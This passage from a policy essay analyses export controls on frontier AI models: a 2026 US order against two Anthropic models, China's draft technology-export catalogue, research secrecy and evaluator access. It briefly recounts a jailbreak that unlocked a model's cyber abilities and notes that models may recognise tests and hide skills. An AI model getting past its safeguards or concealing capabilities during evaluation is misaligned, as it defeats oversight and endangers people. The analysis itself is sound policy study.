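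Fable 5 would pose a further difficulty for the department, because its regulations exempt widely disseminated software. If giving someone access to a model releases it, then opening the model to the general public looks much like publishing it. The department could answer that Anthropic had never offered Fable 5 in China or Russia and hadn't published anything that people could copy. But the second answer would weaken the department's claim that access is a release. Mythos 5 doesn't raise the same problem because it was available only to selected users.

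*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another theory, that the controlled technology is the model's output. Working instructions for a cyberattack could count as information necessary to use controlled equipment or software, and a provider clearly releases an answer by sending it. On this theory, though, a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers. The Harvard Law Review essay also objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular outputs.

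#### Every foreign person

Section 744.22 names particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for all foreigners, including those in allied countries. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent". The government could argue that an order limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade, because spies use front companies and false identities. But the same argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful software.

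A narrower order would have changed little, because Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, Russia and other unsupported countries, as well as companies controlled from those countries. To restrict access much further through export law, the government had to include foreigners it had no particular reason to suspect.

According to Mayer Brown, the department could have taken the more orderly step of adding models above a stated technical threshold to a category that the regulations reserve for newly controlled items. Other developers would then have known whether their models were covered. The June reading of the law hasn't become a general rule, and the bureau's November rule on rented chips doesn't rely on it.

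### Anthropic's foreign staff

The order also barred Anthropic from giving its foreign employees access to the models, including those in its American offices. Permanent residents are exempt, so an Indian engineer with a green card could keep working with Fable 5, but a colleague on a temporary visa could not.

The government had its strongest legal case for restricting employees' direct access to model weights, which both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay regard as much easier to fit into export law than a customer's conversations. But Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, and that over time it would make foreign talent harder to recruit.

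Lutnick's June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5 but left those on Fable 5 unchanged. The two models had the same weights, but the employees could now use only the version with looser safeguards, not the public version, whose safeguards needed fixing.

### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick on June 18 whether other public models had the same capability and whether he had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, section 4817 requires before controlling an emerging technology.

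Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to approve an is-informed letter.

That is a reasonable defence of the letter as a procedure. It doesn't fully answer the members' question, because they asked what the department had to do before treating the models as emerging technology. Other departments might also have raised objections that Commerce missed. The State Department, for example, might have asked what would happen to the British government's testers.

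Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he said CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had done. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to all of them.

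The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to cancel the order, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic wasn't a party to the case.

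Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what either the Export Control Reform Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also invoked the second law's protection for "informational materials" such as books and films, which would help only if the government relied on that law. Lutnick had cited export-control law instead.

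Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and by early December there was no reported ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Courts seldom decide whether an order was lawful once it has stopped affecting anyone. Legion could argue that the court should still decide the case because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but it would have to show a real prospect that he would. Two models therefore went offline because the government claimed that access to a hosted model is an export, without a judge ruling on that claim.

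### Why the government acted

The official reason for the order was the jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a bypass that made a cyber weapon operable. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's stronger model.

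Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. It later gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. If these tests are right, military intelligence in China could already get everything in Amazon's report from a Chinese model.

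The tests are Anthropic's own, and they cover only what Amazon extracted. Officials could reasonably worry about what a more determined attacker might get through the same gap, since Fable 5 had the same weights as a model that could outperform nearly all human experts at exploiting flaws. Anthropic says the technique was too narrow for that and revealed no abilities unique to Mythos. The government's case on this point depends on evidence it hasn't published. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler credited CAISI with the risk assessment, so publishing its findings would do much to show whether the order was justified.

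#### Punishment or pressure

Critics instead linked the order to Anthropic's dispute with the administration. The company was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, a decision that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found to rest on a "slim" record. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, writing that "every passing day" proved him right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

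*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay for the think tank Foreign Policy In Focus, calls the designation and the export order a "double-pronged attack" and points out that the government left GPT-5.5 alone. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and the model completed it in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview had succeeded more often, but the gap seems too small to justify an emergency order against only one company's models.

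Other facts fit badly with revenge as the main motive. The warning came from Amazon, which loses money when Anthropic's business suffers. The government withdrew the order after 18 days in return for promises Anthropic could accept, whereas it has defended the supply-chain designation in court for months. On the day it partly exempted Mythos 5, it also asked OpenAI, with which it had no quarrel, to restrict GPT-5.6.

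Accounts of the phone calls on June 12 suggest a third motive. Administration officials told FOX Business that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to the company said that it never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. These accounts are compatible. Anthropic may have been willing to repair the model but not to withdraw it that afternoon based on a phone call, and officials may have treated that as a refusal. Multiple sources also told FOX Business that officials had told Anthropic in advance that the release would be the first test of the new executive order.

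Officials have since said openly that they can use export controls this way. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order. In October, Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, went further. He agreed in an interview with The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). By his account, Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

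Michael's remark can't prove what Lutnick intended, because Michael is hostile to Anthropic, he was speaking four months later, and the order came from Commerce, not the Pentagon. But by then he had become a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for relations with the leading developers, so his view matters for what they can expect next time.

The government's desire to make Anthropic cooperate explains more of the record than either of the other motives alone. It explains why the order came so quickly, why the government treated OpenAI differently after OpenAI agreed to its requests, and why the terms for withdrawing the order cover future models as well as the one with the flaw. The jailbreak was probably a real concern, and it gave officials an opportunity to act. The earlier quarrel may have made them quicker to interpret hesitation as defiance, though that would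 be hard to prove without records of the calls.

Whatever the motive, the order worked because Anthropic had a lot to lose. Bove notes that the company was preparing to go public, and investors would want to know whether the government could switch off its best products again. Foreign customers had the same worry, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). CyberScoop reported that when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order states that it does not require approval.

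## China's controls on the export of AI technology

China controls exports of AI technology mostly through a published list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The list dates from 2001, and the Ministry of Commerce revises it with the Ministry of Science and Technology. In October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding the country's most capable AI models.

### Prohibited and restricted technologies

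Each entry in the catalogue names a technology and lists its "control points", the features or performance levels that make it subject to export controls. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the catalogue, the entry's number also indicates whether the technology's export is prohibited or restricted (CSET, 2025).

Under China's regulations on technology trade, exporters cannot export technologies listed as prohibited and need a licence for those listed as restricted. Before holding substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer over a restricted technology, the exporter must obtain a letter of intent, which officials have 30 working days to grant or refuse. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which can take another 15 working days. Companies can export unlisted technologies freely, though they must register the contracts.

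The catalogue covers technology, such as designs and production methods, but generally not the products made with it. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) notice of the previous revision, *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), places technology with both civilian and military uses under a separate export-control system.

### The TikTok precedent

In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. On August 28, while ByteDance was talking to possible buyers, the two ministries added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list. TikTok uses this kind of technology to choose which videos its users see. IT Architects Alliance's *Will TikTok's Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?* reports that experts advised ByteDance to pause its negotiations and go through the licensing procedure.

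Beijing could obstruct the proposed 2020 sale of TikTok without forbidding it, because any deal that included the algorithm needed its consent, and TikTok was worth much less without the algorithm. The sale never took place, partly because American courts blocked Trump's measures against the app. A later US law did force a change of ownership, but in the deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to a new American-controlled company instead of selling it.

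TikTok served American users for years without a Chinese technology licence. Beijing objected only when a foreign buyer might acquire the technology behind the app. China's 2026 proposals for AI models draw much the same distinction between foreigners using a technology and acquiring it.

### The talks of July 2026

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* dates the closed-door talks on foreign access to Chinese models to June 2026. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and the state planning agency was involved. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

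Reuters reported the talks in July. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the possible restrictions extended to models they hadn't yet released, according to AsiaOne. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials were considering limiting funding for AI start-ups and might also make the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

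A Financial Times report later that month, summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, described a plan to limit foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of important training data. Under the plan, foreign customers could still use the models as a service. Regulators also wanted to stop Western companies from acquiring China's most promising start-ups.

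The US order against Anthropic may have influenced the talks, which began the same month. But Beijing also had its own reason to worry, because attackers could use a capable Chinese model against Chinese systems as well as American ones. RANE notes that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws.

On July 17 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness", and in the same speech he called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government had not yet decided how to balance these two goals, although some observers concluded that China had decided to keep releasing its models.

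### What Announcement No. 48 changed

On October 16, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, proposed revising the catalogue and created a registration duty that applied immediately.

The proposed revision lists 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. It has no legal force until the ministries adopt it. Comments closed on November 15, and no final version had been reported by early December. That isn't unusual, because the previous revision came out more than five months after its comment period ended. The previous revision also took effect the day the ministries published it, so exporters may get no time to prepare for this one either.

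The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses someone to use it there. It must also register if a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or the one who actually controls it. The ministry can require registration in other cases by giving notice. The duty also covers exports that had begun before October 16 but weren't complete.

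Companies use the form to report who is exporting the technology, who will receive it, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. The announcement doesn't require approval or set a waiting period. In theory, a company could register and complete an export that the draft would prohibit, although few are likely to try. Officials still learn about sensitive deals in advance and have a chance to discourage them.

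Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, carried by CCTV News in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A cautious company will probably register when in doubt, which would give officials more information than the rule requires.

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. But revisions have been infrequent. The one in July 2025 was only the fourth since the catalogue began, according to JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency (*輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正*, 2025). Adding the most capable AI models is also a bigger step than updating an entry on batteries.

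### Which AI technologies the draft covers

The draft restricts a large model if it reaches 10<sup>26</sup> training operations or 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten best in the world. The American AI Diffusion Rule uses the same threshold for training operations.

The parameter test already applies to some leading Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) called it the largest open-source model in the world when it came out in July. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 3.5 trillion, according to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*.

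The computing threshold is harder to reach. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses to process that token. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Its total parameter count was also well below the size limit.

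Anyone with the weights can count a model's parameters, but the number is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. A developer can stay below 2 trillion parameters by training a smaller model for longer. The ranking test would cover such a model if it performed well enough, but the result depends on which comparison officials use and when. A model could become restricted because a competitor withdrew a better one. The best model in China would not qualify on rank if ten American models were ahead of it.

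The draft's prohibitions depend more on a model's connection to the state. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data. The draft would also ban exports of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. A developer that sells to both the Chinese government and foreign companies would therefore have a reason to keep its products for each separate.

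The draft would also prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws. The ministry says criminals or hostile groups could use the malicious-code technology against infrastructure, military systems and government networks (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

These categories are hard to apply to general-purpose models because the same model may write harmless software, find flaws and write an attack. If the ability to find flaws made a model a restricted cyber tool, GLM 5.2 might need a licence regardless of its size. A ban on any model that could write malicious code would cover much of the industry, so officials presumably have more specialised systems in mind.

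The draft also restricts design technology for advanced AI chips whose components sit close together on a shared base or in stacks. But the ministry promises automatic licences when Chinese companies send designs to foreign factories, because many of these companies still need those factories. The American rule of November 2026 makes it harder for these companies to use them.

### Use of a model and transfer of its technology

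The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model through an API, app or website doesn't receive the technology, so the developer needs no export licence. Installing the model abroad transfers the technology, so the developer needs permission.

The ministry also exempts lightweight versions that run on users' own devices. The exemption doesn't follow from the ministry's test, since a model on a phone in Brazil has left China. A better explanation is that exporting a small version gives away much less than exporting the full model.

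The June order against Anthropic treated use itself as an export, so the two governments would treat the same transactions differently.

| Transaction | China's draft, for a restricted model | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner abroad uses the model over the internet | No licence | Licence |
| A foreigner inside the country uses it | No licence | Licence, except for permanent residents |
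| The developer installs the weights abroad | Licence, sometimes automatic | Licence |
| A foreign company buys the developer | Registration for now | Not covered; other US laws apply |

The difference partly reflects how each country's companies distribute their models. Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access to its models, so an order that exempted API use would hardly have affected its foreign customers. Chinese developers gained many of their foreign users by letting them download models, so Beijing would have to regulate the release of weights if it wanted more control over where its technology goes.

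China's approach also lets its companies keep earning money from foreign API customers. A service hosted in China remains subject to Chinese law, so officials could later order the company to cut off foreign users. A foreign business that switched from downloaded weights to a Chinese API would therefore become more dependent on Beijing. However, the government's promise of automatic licences for open releases suggests that creating this dependence is not its main aim.

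China's exemption for hosted use also needs an explanation beyond fear of misuse. A criminal could ask a hosted model to help with an attack, and a foreign competitor could distill it through an API, although the developer can at least monitor and ban those customers. The exemption makes more sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep the underlying technology, and the companies that own it, in Chinese hands, which was also one of the concerns in the July talks.

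Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, makes a version of this argument in Global Times. He says an up-to-date catalogue helps prevent other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. In 2020 he said publicly that ByteDance might need a licence to sell TikTok.

The June order was about use, and the US government apparently wanted influence over one developer's releases. The Chinese government has less need for such an emergency order because it can call companies into private meetings, as it did in July.

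China's draft at least gives developers numerical thresholds and an opportunity to comment, whereas Anthropic learned of the restrictions it faced from a private letter. But the thresholds show only when a developer needs a licence, not whether officials will grant it. The ministry can also add registration requirements by notice, which leaves it considerable discretion.

### An example with three customers

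An unpublished model with 3 trillion parameters, held by a developer in Hangzhou, would be restricted because of its size even if it had been trained without sensitive state data.

If a retailer in Brazil uses a Chinese developer's model through an API on servers in China, the developer needs no export licence and, on the ministry's interpretation, has nothing to register. If the developer later runs the model on its own servers in Singapore to answer customers faster, it has to send the weights out of China, which would be an export under the draft. However, Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) notes that a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could benefit from easier procedures such as automatic licensing.

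A bank in Jakarta wants the model in its own data centre to avoid sending customer records to China. At present the developer must register the deal before delivering the weights. If the ministries adopt the draft, the developer will need a letter of intent before serious negotiations and a licence after signing the contract. The two reviews could add 45 working days to the time spent negotiating. The developer would also have to send new weights to Jakarta for each major update, and it isn't clear whether the original licence would cover them.

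Finally, the developer considers publishing the weights for anyone to download. For now it would register the release. Under the final rules it would apply for an automatic licence, and the ministry says such exports could generally go ahead as soon as the company reports them. The bank could then download the model.

The developer could therefore face a longer review for giving its model to one known customer than for publishing it openly. The ministry favors open release because it wants to support open-source development. A company that doesn't want to publish its best model, however, would find it much easier under the draft to sell API access abroad than a private installation.

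### Models that are already public

The draft doesn't cover technology already in the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper. This is sensible, because a licence requirement couldn't recover copies foreign companies have already downloaded.

A new model, by contrast, isn't yet public when its developer asks to release it. The ministry has promised automatic licences, but it hasn't explained what would happen if officials wanted to stop a particular release. A model that fell under one of the prohibitions presumably couldn't be released at all. It is also uncertain how much an earlier release protects an improved version of the model, or the training methods its developer kept secret.

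The early evidence is reassuring for open developers. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22, within six days of the announcement. But the account was trying to calm foreign users and would have had little reason to publicise a company that was struggling to register.

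A lawyer quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) expects little disruption because the draft covers only core and advanced technologies. That may be true for most exporters, but many foreign developers want the most advanced models.

The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so. The article warns that a cut-off could be devastating for start-ups and research institutions that rely on these models. The effect would be gradual, however, because users would keep the models they had and miss only later ones, so Beijing's leverage over them depends on how much they need the next release.

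### Foreign models in China

China is much more restrictive about foreign models entering the country. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The measures also set rules for what models may produce. If a service based abroad doesn't comply, the regulator can have other agencies block it.

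The measures don't apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore experiment with a downloaded foreign model without the official clearance a company would need to use it in a public chatbot.

Domestic developers gain a large market with little direct foreign competition. Apple, which offered ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere, chose Alibaba's AI for phones sold in China, as Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025. The lack of competition results both from the Chinese government's restrictions and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusal to serve customers in China.

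Some people in China have nonetheless used Claude without knowing it, if Anthropic is right about the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on.

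## Access to research results, researchers and models under study

China's draft catalogue does not restrict published research, and US policy has largely left university research unrestricted since 1985. The American policy followed a dispute over cryptography, the science of secret codes. Academics had begun publishing in a field that had long belonged almost entirely to the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

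### Cryptography and the right to publish

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was about to hold a symposium that included several papers on new encryption methods. A member warned it by letter that presenting them could violate the Arms Export Control Act. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the writer gave only his home address but worked for the National Security Agency. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress scholarly work, citing a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would back them in court.

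Other pressure was official. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret, under threat of two years in prison. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. Inman also sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptography research, but the bill was "dead on arrival", according to a Stanford Magazine article that a reader quotes in a comment on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014).

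The two sides settled on a voluntary review. Authors could send the NSA a manuscript when they sent it to a journal, and could ignore the agency's advice. By 1982 the NSA had seen about 46 papers and objected to two, and it resolved both cases with the authors. The arrangement left the legal questions unresolved. Wallerstein doubted that it would work in other fields, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers and a government agency that understood their work. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach the public before the agency could react.

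President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), set the policy for federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. An agency that wants to keep such results secret must classify them, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. It may not otherwise restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which leaves room for export law. The definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research, so the directive does not protect most of the work an AI company keeps private.

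The courts came closest to settling the constitutional question in the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student. The State Department told him he needed a munitions licence to publish it. He sued, and the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that requiring a licence before publishing encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The rules gave officials "boundless discretion", set no time limit once an application reached the president, and barred courts from reviewing the final decision. They also exempted a printed program while covering the same program on a disk.

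The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew its 1999 opinion in Bernstein's favour that September to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue. The opinion therefore binds no court, though anyone challenging a similar licence can still use its reasoning. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, because the opinion concerned code that people write for one another to read.

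### The encryption findings of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reopened the dispute on December 5, 2026, when they announced that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They won't publish their methods. The newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses.

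The government may want more than consultation. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for such work and give the agency a first look at the findings. Reuters also reported that the leading developers had already paused the work. Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), written for Axios, reports that the administration had asked for the pause but that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed these accounts on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

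The case for secrecy is stronger than it was in 1977, when academics were publishing better ways to protect messages, because these findings could help someone read them. Replacing the vulnerable systems also takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. But their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

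A private request is also much harder to challenge than the licence requirement Bernstein faced, because if a company agrees to stop, there is no refusal for a judge to review. Anthropic and OpenAI have more reason to comply than the academics of the 1970s, who could ignore the NSA with little consequence. The government has delayed products from both companies.

### What companies hold back

Companies also withhold research without a government asking them to. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back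 Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher on Google's 2017 work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

A six-month delay slows other researchers, but selective withholding does more harm because it distorts what they believe. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the scientists' claim that DeepMind held back work showing its own models doing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, readers of the published papers would overestimate both companies' models. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that its approval process saves staff from wasting effort on papers that won't be cleared, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

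Companies can also release safety information late. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*).

Newer companies publish even less in scientific journals. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis examined all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that more than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of all citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study didn't count blog posts or technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work, so it understates how much they disclose. But technical reports can also omit important details.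 OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety.

Finally, companies use models internally that nobody outside can buy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November 2026, described staff who thought their companies' strongest models were too dangerous to release. Keeping such a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but it also gives the company's researchers tools that academics and competitors lack, and lets the company decide what outsiders learn about the model.

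### Results without the model

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). OpenAI posted about a third as many manuscripts that day as Ioannidis found for all 317 companies over 28 years.

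Mathematics suits this kind of release unusually well, because a reader can check a proof without knowing who or what produced it. The Xena Project (November 2026) wrote in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, which left roughly 400 for people to read. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error.

A correct proof reveals little about the model that produced it. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) notes that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The 372 results therefore represent progress on roughly 9% of the problems, but only OpenAI can repeat or vary the experiment. Other mathematicians can build on the results, but they can't put their own questions to the model or find out whether it fails on a problem because the problem is hard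 or because it needed a second attempt. Because OpenAI chose the problems, it also had a large influence for a time on which parts of mathematics advanced.

Access to the encryption findings is even more restricted. Outsiders have neither the model nor the results, so they have to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat to the public. Anthropic has at least set up a group of 21 cryptographers to advise on disclosure, according to 字母榜's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026).

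### Controls on researchers

China tries to keep its AI researchers' knowledge at home by controlling travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would reveal secrets. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip afterwards. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The effect on research is hard to measure, because DeepSeek kept publishing its methods. Its staff did, however, have fewer chances to meet foreign researchers or join foreign laboratories.

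The United States mostly controls which researchers can enter the country. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. CSET estimated in 2021 that it could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. In September 2025 President Trump added, initially for one year, a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B visas, the main permit for skilled foreign workers. A large AI company can afford that for a researcher it badly wants, but a university usually can't.

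Visa limits can also move work abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinational companies responded to H-1B limits by hiring more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. A country can also build a strong team from people who never left. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. They found that more than half had studied and worked only in China, so no American visa rule could have kept their skills from DeepSeek.

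The NSA's reported proposal to require security clearances would also exclude foreign researchers from sensitive cryptography work, because the government normally grants clearances only to US citizens. That would include green-card holders, whom the June order against Anthropic spared.

Employers can also restrict researchers' movement through non-compete terms. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some British staff from joining a rival for up to a year, on full pay. AI companies release several generations of models in a year, so much of what a researcher knew will be out of date by then. Most non-compete terms are unenforceable in California, so the company has less power over its staff there.

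The best evidence on the effects of noncompete agreements comes from another industry. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx and colleagues found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8% less often than before, relative to inventors in similar states. The effect was strongest for those with narrow technical skills, which many frontier AI researchers also have.

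### What an outside evaluator can see

Evaluators are supposed to tell the public whether a company's claims about its model are true. Their findings depend on how much access they have to the model and to the company, including its internal records. Kembery and colleagues distinguish sampling a model's answers from inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying it.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
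|---|---|---|
| API with safeguards | What an ordinary user can get, and how to get past the safeguards | What the model could do if it didn't refuse |
| Version without safeguards | Dangerous skills that refusals would mask | Skills the model fails to show in tests |
| Fine-tuning and full reasoning | Skills that more training can bring out, and signs that the model recognises a test | How the model produces its answers internally |
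| Weights | Its internal workings, and how it behaves after alteration | What happened during training and use inside the company |
| Internal records and staff | Incidents, gaps in monitoring and results the company left out | Whatever the company never recorded |

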